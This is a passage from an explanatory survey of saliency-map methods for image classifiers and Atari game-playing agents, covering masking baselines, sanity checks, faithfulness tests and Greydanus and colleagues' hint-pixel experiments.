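An unconstrained search for a mask can also exploit oddities of the network. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi use a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring cells and shift the mask randomly during the search. A successor, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), fixes the mask's area in advance, so the user no longer has to balance its size against its effect.

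| Method | Main choices besides the fill | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | Size, step | 441 queries in the example above |
| LIME | Segmentation, kernel width, number of copies | About 1,000 queries |
| Exact Shapley values | Regions | 16,384 queries for 14 regions |
| Kernel SHAP | Regions, number of combinations | One query per sampled combination |
| RISE | Grid, share of cells kept, number of masks | 4,000 to 8,000 queries |
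| Learned mask | Penalties, resolution, starting mask | 300 steps, each with a gradient |

### What should replace the hidden pixels?

All of these methods need a baseline to replace the pixels they hide. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, uses the model's average output over all plausible values of the hidden pixels, given the visible ones. This average is hard to compute, so most users use a simple fill instead, and each choice of fill involves a different assumption about what missing content looks like.

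A flat grey square adds four sharp edges to the photograph. The *RISE* paper warns that the classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a flat background for a balloon. A flat colour can also fail to hide what it covers. Lindl and colleagues tried eight rules for choosing the fill colour on a photograph of a band-aid, and LIME never ranked the band-aid as the most important superpixel. They explain that LIME works poorly when the fill resembles the original colour or when the outline of a superpixel reveals what was inside it.

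Blacking out part of an image works well when black already represents empty space. Huber and colleagues note that black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so blacking out a character roughly deletes it. But on a microscope slide of stained tissue, a black square looks unlike any tissue, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that it distorts the scores. If a network detects black balls, a black patch may even add one.

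Blurring, which Greydanus and colleagues used on game frames, avoids hard edges but preserves colour and rough shape. A network that recognises oranges by their colour could give almost the same output for a blurred orange, so the map would wrongly show the orange as unimportant. The *RISE* paper reports that good classifiers often compensate for small blurred regions by using the surroundings and the remaining coarse information.

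A generative model can instead fill the removed region with plausible content. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) argue in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* that this respects the relationships between parts of an image, which blur and noise ignore. Lindl and colleagues combined LIME with a newer infilling model, and the resulting map highlighted the band-aid. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, their filled images scored 6.7, compared with 30.5 for flat colour and 56.5 for an older infilling model, so an infill can be less realistic than flat colour. The newer model also increased the time per map from 4.4 to about 12 seconds and made repeated maps agree slightly less.

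Infilling can restore the evidence it is meant to remove. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips, the infilling model painted them back from slivers of red left at the edges, until the researchers widened the mask by a few pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, describe a harder case, adapted from Ribeiro and colleagues' study of huskies and wolves. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an infilling model used to replace the snow will paint more snow. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the map doesn't show that it relies on snow. Widening the mask would not help, because snow is the most plausible replacement.

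Picard and colleagues compared 11 baselines and found that those that removed more information also moved the image further from what the network had seen in training. For most baselines, the network still predicted a class with high confidence when the baseline filled the whole image, so an image that looks empty to a person may not be empty to the network. They instead optimised an image so that the activations just before the final layer are zero. This baseline struck a better balance between removing information and staying close to the training images, but making it requires access to the network's interior.

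### Images unlike those in training

A network trained only on whole photographs hasn't learned how to handle one full of black squares, and the squares themselves may affect which label it predicts. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and a ResNet-50 labelled the altered images "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". Across many photographs, masking pushed its predictions towards a few classes such as "maze" and "carton". Once a quarter of an image was black, the labels mostly had little to do with its content.

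A drop in the score for "flatworm" may therefore mean that the square hid the flatworm, or that it made the image look more like a crossword. The map can't separate these effects. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for the ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, and the most important regions agreed across colours little more than randomly chosen regions would. Methods that hide many regions at once reveal evidence that appears in more than one place, but they also produce the strangest images.

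With a vision transformer, a user who has access to the network can drop the tokens of the hidden patches instead of filling the patches in. In Jain and colleagues' tests, this largely removed the bias. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) extends the idea by switching off the parts of a model that correspond to the hidden region. But Sridhar, Xue and Wong found in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) that modifying a transformer to ignore hidden patches did not always help much. In one of their tests on medical images, the change reduced a measure of the skew in predictions only from 0.170 to 0.150.

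Sridhar and colleagues' own remedy is to apply a learned linear correction to the network's logits without changing the network itself, which reduced the same measure to 0.009. The problem it addresses is serious, since masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan had changed one transformer's diagnosis from "tumour" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. However, they fit the correction so that masked images get the same label as the whole image, even when the mask covers the tumour, so it may also hide some real losses of evidence.

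### When queries are all one has

Masking methods suit a model behind an online service, and they work for many kinds of output. The *RISE* paper, for example, contains separate maps for the words "horse" and "carriage" in a caption. If the service returns only a label, LIME and RISE can still use a score of 1 when the label stays the same and 0 when it changes. But a sliding square would show only the regions that change the label when hidden one at a time.

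The scores in these maps also correspond to edits that anyone can repeat. To test another method's map, which had highlighted the rear bumper of a truck, Fong and Vedaldi covered the bumper, and the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. A gradient doesn't directly predict the effect of removing an object, but it has the advantage of describing the network's behaviour at the real photograph, with no mask to distort the network's output.

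In the *RISE* paper's comparison, RISE scored better than Grad-CAM on both networks, even though it had no access to their internals. But the scoring also involved removing and restoring pixels, which may favour a method built on masks. RISE also needs far more computation than Grad-CAM, since it queries the network thousands of times for each map.

A user who can only query the model also can't use most remedies for masked images. Dropping tokens requires control of the network, and Sridhar and colleagues' correction requires its logits. The user can still choose the fill, including a generative one, because the image is filled before it reaches the model. The pathology review recommends trying several mask sizes and checking whether repeated LIME runs rank the regions similarly. Repeating the map with several fills also makes sense, although a region that stays dark in every map may still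 contain snow that the infill put back.

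## Do the maps reflect what the model has learned?

Researchers have no correct map to compare a saliency map with, because they don't already know which pixels the network used. They therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by damaging the network, damaging the image, or building a case in which they know the answer in advance.

### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that because a network's weights hold what it has learned, a map of that learning should at least change when random numbers replace the weights. In their parameter randomisation test, they computed a map for a photograph, randomised the network's top layer and computed the map again. They repeated this down the network, layer by layer, until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for the Inception network. In a variant, they randomised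 one layer at a time and left the others intact.

They compared the maps before and after with several measures. Spearman rank correlation, which they computed both with and without the signs of the scores, compares how two maps rank the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch, and another measure compares the directions of their edges.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input gave a mixed result. The rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when the map values kept their signs, but it stayed high when the signs were removed. In the maps without signs, a viewer could still make out the bird in the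 photograph after several steps of randomization.

The bird remains visible because these methods multiply by the pixel values. Black pixels therefore score 0 whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape on any network's map.

Guided backpropagation's maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a neural network. Adebayo and colleagues show how a convolutional network with a single layer of random filters can produce this effect. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are on. In a uniform area the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge different units are on, so the gradient changes and the outline appears.

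They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training set but only chance accuracy on new images. Their gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, so a viewer could have mistaken its map for a sensible explanation of a network that had learned nothing general about digits.

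*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and also found that maps from methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified change when the model's weights are randomized. Researchers have since applied the test to maps for game-playing agents.

### Does the test measure the method or the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on what the network was trained to do. A picture from the standard set of handwritten digits contains only the digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, so faithful maps of the two could look alike.

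They built tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one task, they joined a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, to one from another group, such as a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Its maps also differed as they should when the task was to name a shape drawn beside a digit.

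The evidence consists of example maps compared by eye, but it refutes the idea that guided backpropagation always ignores the model. On ordinary photographs, a user still couldn't tell a trained network's map from a random one's, so the method isn't safe to use there. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods they tried could pass.

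Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measure. SSIM multiplies several terms, one of which is:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would have a covariance of about 0 and a similarity close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. Speckled gradient maps therefore score better because of their noise. The choice of measure had already affected Adebayo and colleagues' own results. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did, although Grad-CAM counted as a pass.

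Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it, whether trained or random. Strongly active units tend to keep their influence. If two equally large groups of units feed into a random layer, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3% by Binder and colleagues' formula. In a ResNet, skip connections carry information past a randomised layer, and the logits before and after randomisation remained correlated.

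These arguments explain why a good map might change only a little when part of the network is random. They are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same when the whole network was random.

Binder and colleagues also blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and LRP did clearly better than the gradient and integrated gradients, roughly the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. Some of these researchers helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome. But their recommendation is modest. They suggest using randomisation to check whether a map depends on the weights, but not to rank the methods that pass.

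### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

Blurring regions in order of their scores is a form of the deletion test, which usually removes pixels from most to least salient and plots the probability of the predicted class. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should produce a large area.

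The two-patch function from the earlier sections, min(1, x1 + x2), shows how these tests can go wrong. Add a third patch that has no influence, and suppose a map ranks the three patches in one of these orders:

| Order on the map | Output as patches disappear | Output as patches return |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

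The correct order is 1, 2, 3. The insertion test gives the same score to 1, 3, 2, which puts a useful patch last. The deletion test can't distinguish 1, 3, 2 from 3, 1, 2, which puts the useless patch first. More generally, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that removing one of two interchangeable features has no effect, so the deletion test wrongly treats whichever is removed first as useless.

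Both tests also feed the network images unlike those it was trained on, a problem they share with the masking methods. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain as a remedy. The experimenter removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, their unfamiliarity no longer explains a drop in accuracy.

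But the new network may not use the same evidence as the original. Suppose the original network recognises Pomeranians by the lawn, and a faithful map highlights the lawn. A new network trained on the same photographs with the lawn removed could learn to use the dog's face and be just as accurate. The test would then reject a correct map, as Zhou and colleagues point out. It measures how much information about the label remains in the images, which can differ from what the original network used.

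Scores from removal tests also depend on how the experimenter removes parts of the input. Tomsett and colleagues reported in 2020 that these scores vary with implementation details. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares three attribution methods on a network that predicts whether film reviews are positive, so the methods score words instead of pixels. When the test deleted words, the method that deletes one word at a time came first, with 0.541 against 0.477 and 0.466. When the test substituted plausible words, a method based on plausible substitutes came first. The third method, which hides words behind a padding symbol, came last in both of these tests but first when the test also used padding. Ju and colleagues argue that a removal test is itself an attribution method, so a high score shows agreement between two methods rather than faithfulness.

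Image rankings may be harder to manipulate. Elisha and colleagues used black pixels in their tests, but found consistent trends when they also tried blur, noise and other fills. Their own criticism is that the common scores track only the predicted class. One of their scores instead tracks the gap between two classes' probabilities as pixels are removed. None of these scores measures whether a map helps a person, and they match human performance poorly.

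### Planting the answer

A more direct test is to train a network on images in which only one feature can predict the label. Zhou and colleagues did this with photographs of easily confused bird species. They assigned the labels at random, so the birds could not predict them, and then altered part of every image with a positive label using a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. A network that labels new images correctly must be using the alteration.

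They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy on new images. For these networks, nearly all of a map's total score should fall inside the region where the alteration can appear. This also applies to images without the alteration, because a network can use a missing watermark as evidence for the negative label.

None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its score inside regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map. The methods often did better when the evidence was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one. Most maps also did not shift clearly towards the planted feature as training progressed and the networks relied on it more. SHAP's maps for watermarks were the main exception.

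Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object to planted-feature tests in general because a trained network may use only part of what the experimenter planted. In a toy example, they trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network labelled both images correctly, and still did when it saw only the edge objects, but it was right only half the time when it saw only the central ones. A test that required the map to highlight both objects would penalise a faithful map. This objection largely doesn't apply to Zhou and colleagues' measure, which requires only that the score fall somewhere inside the altered region.

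Zhang and colleagues set their networks' weights by hand instead of training them. Their main network counts the pixels of several known colours and picks the colour with the most. To detect one colour, it checks the red, green and blue values separately, adds up the matches, subtracts 2 and sets negative results to zero. Three matches give 1, and two or fewer give 0. Every pixel of the winning colour therefore counts equally for the answer, every pixel of a rival colour counts equally against it, and the background has no effect.

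They scored each map from 0 to 1 by how well it covered the right pixels and avoided the wrong ones, and set the pass mark at 0.5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Passed with the true background colour as the baseline, failed with black |
| LIME | Passed or failed depending on how it divided the image into superpixels |
| DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP | Passed if signs were ignored, failed if evidence for and against had to be separated |
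| Grad-CAM, extremal perturbations | Passed for evidence in favour, with allowance for their blurry maps |

The background had the value 20 in each colour channel, which a person can barely tell from black (0). But the network had extra units that responded unpredictably to any unfamiliar colour, added to imitate how trained networks respond to strange images. A nearly invisible error in the baseline was therefore enough to make two methods fail, and for a real photograph nobody knows the right baseline.

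Because they knew the correct answer, Zhang and colleagues could also check the removal tests. They ranked eight methods by how well they matched the correct answer, then compared that ranking with the one each test produced, where a correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. In the condition closest to ordinary practice, the correlation was 0.02 for the insertion test, no better than chance, and 0.47 for the deletion test. When they switched off the network's unpredictable response to unfamiliar colours, the figures rose to 0.42 and 0.61. In a simpler task with a single colour, both were above 0.9, so the insertion test can work well in some conditions. A network that counts colours is very different from one that recognises dogs, and Zhang and colleagues present their setup as a way to catch bad methods, not to certify good ones.

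### An impossibility theorem

Experiments test particular networks, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general limit for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

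The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how a small change in one feature from its current value would affect the output, for example whether the output would rise or fall. It assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of this small change, and that the model could be any member of a class that includes simple piecewise linear functions. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

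For example, suppose a model's only feature is the brightness of a patch, which is 0 at the baseline and 0.6 in the image. Four such models give the outputs below, with straight lines between the points. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output at 0.6 minus the output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.6 | At 0.9 | Score | If the patch gets slightly brighter |
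|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| B | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Output rises |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Output falls |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No change |

Models A, B and C get the same score and behave differently near the image. A and D behave the same near the image and get different scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models exist for any score and any pair of local behaviours the user wants to tell apart. They express the result in terms of two rates, both taken for the least favourable model: how often the user correctly accepts a hypothesis when it is true (specificity), and how often the user correctly rejects it when the alternative is true (sensitivity). For any rule based only on the scores,

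specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a network ignores a watermark on an X-ray, and a positive score doesn't show that strengthening the watermark would raise the network's output.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient when changes are small enough. In the table, the gradient is 0, 1, −1 and 0, which matches the last column. But the gradient is worse at describing large changes, as the saturation example showed, so it isn't the better method for every question.

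The theorem covers the worst case over a whole class of models, and training might produce only the well-behaved ones. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues studied a simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients and found that the sign of the score gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of several datasets and compared the scores with what happened when they changed features directly. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on tabular data, but on images all five methods were about as good as guessing.

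The image experiment treated each pixel as a feature. This is a harsh test, since a single pixel rarely matters much and people read maps by region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment doesn't show how often reading a trained network's maps by region leads to wrong conclusions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times, for instance with the watermark at different strengths. This is more reliable than a map, but it only helps someone who already suspects the watermark. Zhou and colleagues note that people can't anticipate every artefact in a dataset, which is often why they use maps.

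### Maps that change while the prediction stays the same

Kindermans and colleagues showed in 2017 that a constant shift of the input can change a map without changing the model's behaviour. The four-pixel "dog" classifier from the first section has a logit of 437.9. Adding 10 to every pixel and subtracting 49 from the classifier's constant leaves both the logit and the gradient unchanged. But the gradient multiplied by the input rises from 50.4 to 71.4 for the third pixel, and integrated gradients with a black baseline change in the same way. Moving the baseline from 0 to 10 restores the original scores, so they changed because the baseline, which is meant to represent "no information", stayed fixed when the pixels shifted.

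Ghorbani and colleagues made small, deliberate changes to images that altered the saliency map but not the network's label. Many researchers took this as proof that the methods are unreliable. Ju and colleagues reply that getting the same label is weak evidence that the network reasoned in the same way. With only two classes, even a network that answered at random would keep its label half the time. If the network reaches the same label differently for the altered image, a faithful map ought to change.

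Bhusal and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They show that, for a single-layer model, the change in a gradient map is at most the product of the curvature of the model's activation function, the squared length of its weight vector, and the size of the change to the image. The instability then comes from the model, and the map shows it accurately. Even so, a person who wants to know what the network uses gets an answer that holds only for one exact image.

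### Newer networks and different training

Researchers still use the randomisation test on new architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, a vision transformer designed so that people can interpret the contribution of each image patch. Randomising HiT's weights greatly changed its maps. This result shows that the maps depend on the weights but, given Binder and colleagues' criticism, it can't establish that the patches have the right scores.

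Training can also change the maps. Bhusal and colleagues found that training a network against harmful changes to its input made the maps more concentrated, but much less so on ImageNette, a set of ordinary photographs, than on pictures of clothing. On ImageNette, this training raised the plain gradient's concentration score from 0.51 to 0.53 and lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%. Adding blurring inside the network raised the score to 0.54 and lowered accuracy to 66.6%. The blurring did not reduce faithfulness on a removal-based score, but Bhusal and colleagues do not claim that it made the maps more faithful. The 65 participants in their study rated the maps from networks with blurring as more sufficient and trustworthy, which is evidence of plausibility.

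## What did saliency maps show about Atari agents?

Researchers train most game-playing agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, collects rewards such as points, and adjusts its network to collect more. By 2015 such agents could beat human scores in several games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, but a high score does not show how an agent earned it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made saliency videos of agents playing, with one map for the policy and one for the value estimate in every frame. They used the videos to describe the strategies of strong agents, look for faults in weak ones, and test whether people new to the field could spot an agent that was cheating.

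### Why gradient maps were hard to read

Most earlier maps of Atari agents used the plain gradient. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), for example, applied Simonyan and colleagues' method to a network with two parts, one estimating the value of the current state and one estimating the advantage of each action. According to *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, the maps for the driving game Enduro led to the conclusion that the value part had learned to attend to the road, and the advantage part only to cars immediately in front.

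Greydanus and colleagues found gradient maps hard to interpret, especially over whole games. They explain that the gradient describes a change to the pixels that would raise an output, but that this change may have no physical meaning. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the ball can move or disappear, but a faint speckle never appears across the screen.

"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" supports its claim that blurring gives clearer maps than the gradient with a side-by-side picture, not a measurement. In a notebook comparing the two methods on a single frame, Greydanus (2017) multiplies the gradient maps by 1 for the policy and 15 for the value estimate, and the blur maps by 200 and 100. These factors, set by hand, affect how clear a map looks and make it unsafe to compare the brightness of a policy map with that of a value map.

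### Blurring one location at a time

Each agent had one network that output a policy, with one logit for each action, and a value estimate. The network received one greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels at a time and carried information from earlier frames in an LSTM, a layer that acts as memory. Greydanus and colleagues trained each agent on 40 million frames with A3C, an algorithm that trains the policy (the "actor") and the value estimate (the "critic") together.

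To score a location, they mix the current frame with a blurred copy of it:

altered frame = frame × (1 − M) + blurred copy × M

The blurred copy comes from a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen location and fades along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so its value is about 0.61 five pixels away and 0.14 ten pixels away. The altered frame is blurry at the chosen location and sharp elsewhere. Greydanus and colleagues say this makes the network less certain where things are.

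The policy score of the location is half the squared change in the logits, added up over all actions, and the value score is half the squared change in the value estimate:

S(policy) = ½ × Σ (logit − logit after blurring)²

S(value) = ½ × (value − value after blurring)²

The videos show the first in blue and the second in red.

Scoring every pixel would take 6,400 queries per frame. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 queries (16 × 16), and enlarged the result to the size of the screen. The same 256 queries can produce both maps, as in xaitk-saliency's *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a later reimplementation that also holds the agent's memory fixed while it blurs the frame. A 2,000-frame video, the length Greydanus and colleagues studied, still takes 512,000 queries.

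In a hypothetical frame of Pong, the ball covers two pixels and is flying towards the agent's paddle on the right. The Farama Foundation's documentation of the game software lists six actions for Pong, so the policy has six logits. In this example, they are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and one of the 256 locations coincides with the ball. Blurring there leaves only about 4% of the ball's contrast with the background, so the ball almost disappears. If the first logit then falls to 1 and the second rises to 1.5, the policy score is ½ × (1² + 0.5²) = 0.625. If the value estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the value score is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02.

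In this example the blur changed the agent's preferred action from the first to the second, but the score of 0.625 has no sign and doesn't show which action the ball led the agent to favour. The score also counts changes that don't affect the choice. If the blur had raised all six logits by 0.5, the score would have been higher (0.75), even though the softmax function would have given every action the same probability as before. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

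The blur itself biases the scores. It does not change an area of uniform colour, so such an area scores 0 however the network uses it. It also reduces the contrast of small objects more than that of large ones. The middle of a paddle two pixels wide and eight high would keep about a fifth of its contrast.

Greydanus and colleagues hypothesize that their maps are easier to read because the score approximates a gradient in one direction, that of a local blur, which a person can picture.

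### The hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues checked the method on agents when they already knew what the agents relied on, as Zhou and colleagues later did with watermarks on photographs of birds. They trained new agents to copy an expert agent and added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame. For the "overfit" agents, these pixels encoded the expert's most likely action, so the agents could copy the expert without learning anything about the game. The "control" agents saw random values there instead and had to learn from the ball, the paddle and other objects.

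After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level on average, and the researchers could not tell the overfit agents from the others by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested (Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout), with the hint pixels bright for the overfit agents.

The control agents strengthen this test. Both kinds of agent had pixels in the same place, and an edge detector would have highlighted them for both, so the pixels' appearance alone can't explain the bright patch.

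But hint pixels are easy for this method to detect, because they are small and sharp, and blurring a single spot removes the whole hint. The method might have missed a hint repeated in two corners of the screen, as with the dog's two eyes under occlusion, because blurring one copy would leave the other visible. Greydanus and colleagues also present the result as example pictures without a score, and they don't report scrambling the hints of a trained overfit agent to confirm that its play collapsed. They called the example "contrived" in a 2017 workshop version of the paper.

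### Could students spot the overfit agent?

In the next experiment, Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout. In this game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The students answered questions, watched the same videos with saliency maps added, and answered again. Greydanus (2017) describes the students in a blog post as engineering students with little or no experience of such agents.

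One question was which agent had the more robust strategy. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of students:

| Answer | Plain videos | Videos with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| Overfit agent | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

A net seven students switched to the control agent. How strong this evidence is depends on how many switched in each direction, which Greydanus and colleagues do not report. If exactly seven switched, all towards the control agent, coin tosses would produce a split this one-sided, in either direction, about once in 64 tries. If nine switched towards it and two switched away, coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven about once in 15 tries. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the control agent.

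The students also said which visual information each agent mainly used. For the overfit agent, 67.7% named the ball after watching the plain videos, and the same share named the hint pixels after seeing the maps. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. Greydanus and colleagues think this is because the maps showed that the agent also tracked the paddle and the bricks, which is a reasonable explanation but one made after the fact. In the workshop version, they had listed the same 32.3% among the answers of "most respondents".

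All the students saw the plain videos first. A second viewing may help by itself, and students shown new pictures and asked the same question may guess that the researchers expect a new answer. A group that watched the plain videos twice would have separated these effects from the effect of the maps. The students' written comments suggest that the maps mattered, since those who changed their answers generally said they had seen the overfit agent attend to "the green dots".

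The experiment also tested only one game and one kind of flaw. The experimenters knew about the flaw because they had planted it, and it appeared on the screen as a row of dots that isn't part of Breakout. Someone who sees a saliency map highlight those dots needs little knowledge of the game to become suspicious. A shortcut that uses an ordinary part of the game, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong, would be much harder to recognise as a fault, because highlighting the opponent looks reasonable.

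### Strategies of strong agents

Greydanus and colleagues also studied agents that had learned from the games' own rewards, without hints. They watched saliency videos of the Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout agents and noted what stood out. According to Greydanus, they had guessed each agent's strategy beforehand, and all three guesses were wrong.

The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, the researchers had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency map was bright almost only around the agent's own paddle, not at the ball. After the shot, the brightness moved to the ball. The researchers concluded that the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent hardly needs to track them, and that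 it had learned a precise series of actions that wins against this opponent. They took this as evidence that the agent was not robust.

The map doesn't establish all of that. The method blurs only the current frame, so the ball would also be dark on the map of an agent that remembered where the ball was and how fast it was moving, and that agent could be quite robust. The game may also have been less predictable than the explanation requires. According to the Farama Foundation, each action in the standard versions Pong-v0 and Pong-v4 lasts for a random two to four frames, and v0 also repeats actions with a probability of 25%. A fixed series of actions would therefore not always have the same result in either version. Greydanus and colleagues do not say which version they used.

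Later experiments suggest that the conclusion may have been right for a different reason. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), Pong agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball, as the Atari opponent does, played no better than random against other opponents. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle, and their agent could not catch the ball, although its saliency maps had looked sensible. These agents seem to have used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball rather than ignoring it.

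In Space Invaders, a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at rows of aliens. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell from watching the agent play whether it aimed at individual aliens or sprayed shots at dense clusters. The saliency map for the agent's policy first highlighted one alien, the agent fired at it, and the map for its value estimate then highlighted the same alien just before the reward arrived. The researchers interpreted this as aiming, but they admit that the first step is hard to see in their example because the value map is also bright at an alien the agent has just destroyed. Both maps often highlighted the area above the ship, which might help the agent judge whether it has cover or a clear shot.

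Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues found that the far left of the wall lit up suddenly in the value map and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. They describe this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. They had expected possible tunnel sites to be bright from early in the game.

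That describes the map well, but a separate test is needed to show whether it is true of the agent. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* later moved the tunnel in a Breakout game, and the bright patch did not reliably move with it. The paper also counts eight claims that Greydanus and colleagues made from their maps, none backed by a separate experiment.

### What the agent remembers

A dark ball on the map may be one the agent remembers, so interpreting these maps requires accounting for the agent's memory. Greydanus calls this a major limitation of the technique. In a first attempt to measure the effect of memory, the researchers shrank the values in the LSTM's memory by 1% and recorded how much the policy changed. Memory has no layout on the screen, so the result is a curve over time instead of a heatmap.

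In Pong and Breakout, the curve peaked just before the ball reached the paddle, but in Space Invaders it showed no clear pattern. Greydanus and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn that the policy might be most sensitive at that moment to any disturbance, whether to memory or to the frame. Similarly, a region may brighten from one video frame to the next because the agent has begun to use it, or because the policy has become more sensitive to any change. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to compare the effect of the memory change with that of an equally small change elsewhere in the network.

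### How the maps changed during training

The researchers saved copies of each agent during training and made maps for copies about ten million frames apart. At first the maps were diffuse. In Breakout, the policy map later concentrated on the ball and paddle, and the value map on the corner of the wall where the agent would tunnel. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents' maps were bright around the shield in front of the ship, and these agents seemed to spray bullets upwards. Fully trained agents' maps highlighted particular enemies, including the valuable ship at the top of the screen. The Pong maps changed little, shifting slightly towards the ball.

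All the copies received frames from games that the fully trained agent had played. This makes the maps easy to compare, but a half-trained agent might rarely reach those positions, so its maps for those frames may show little about how it plays its own games.

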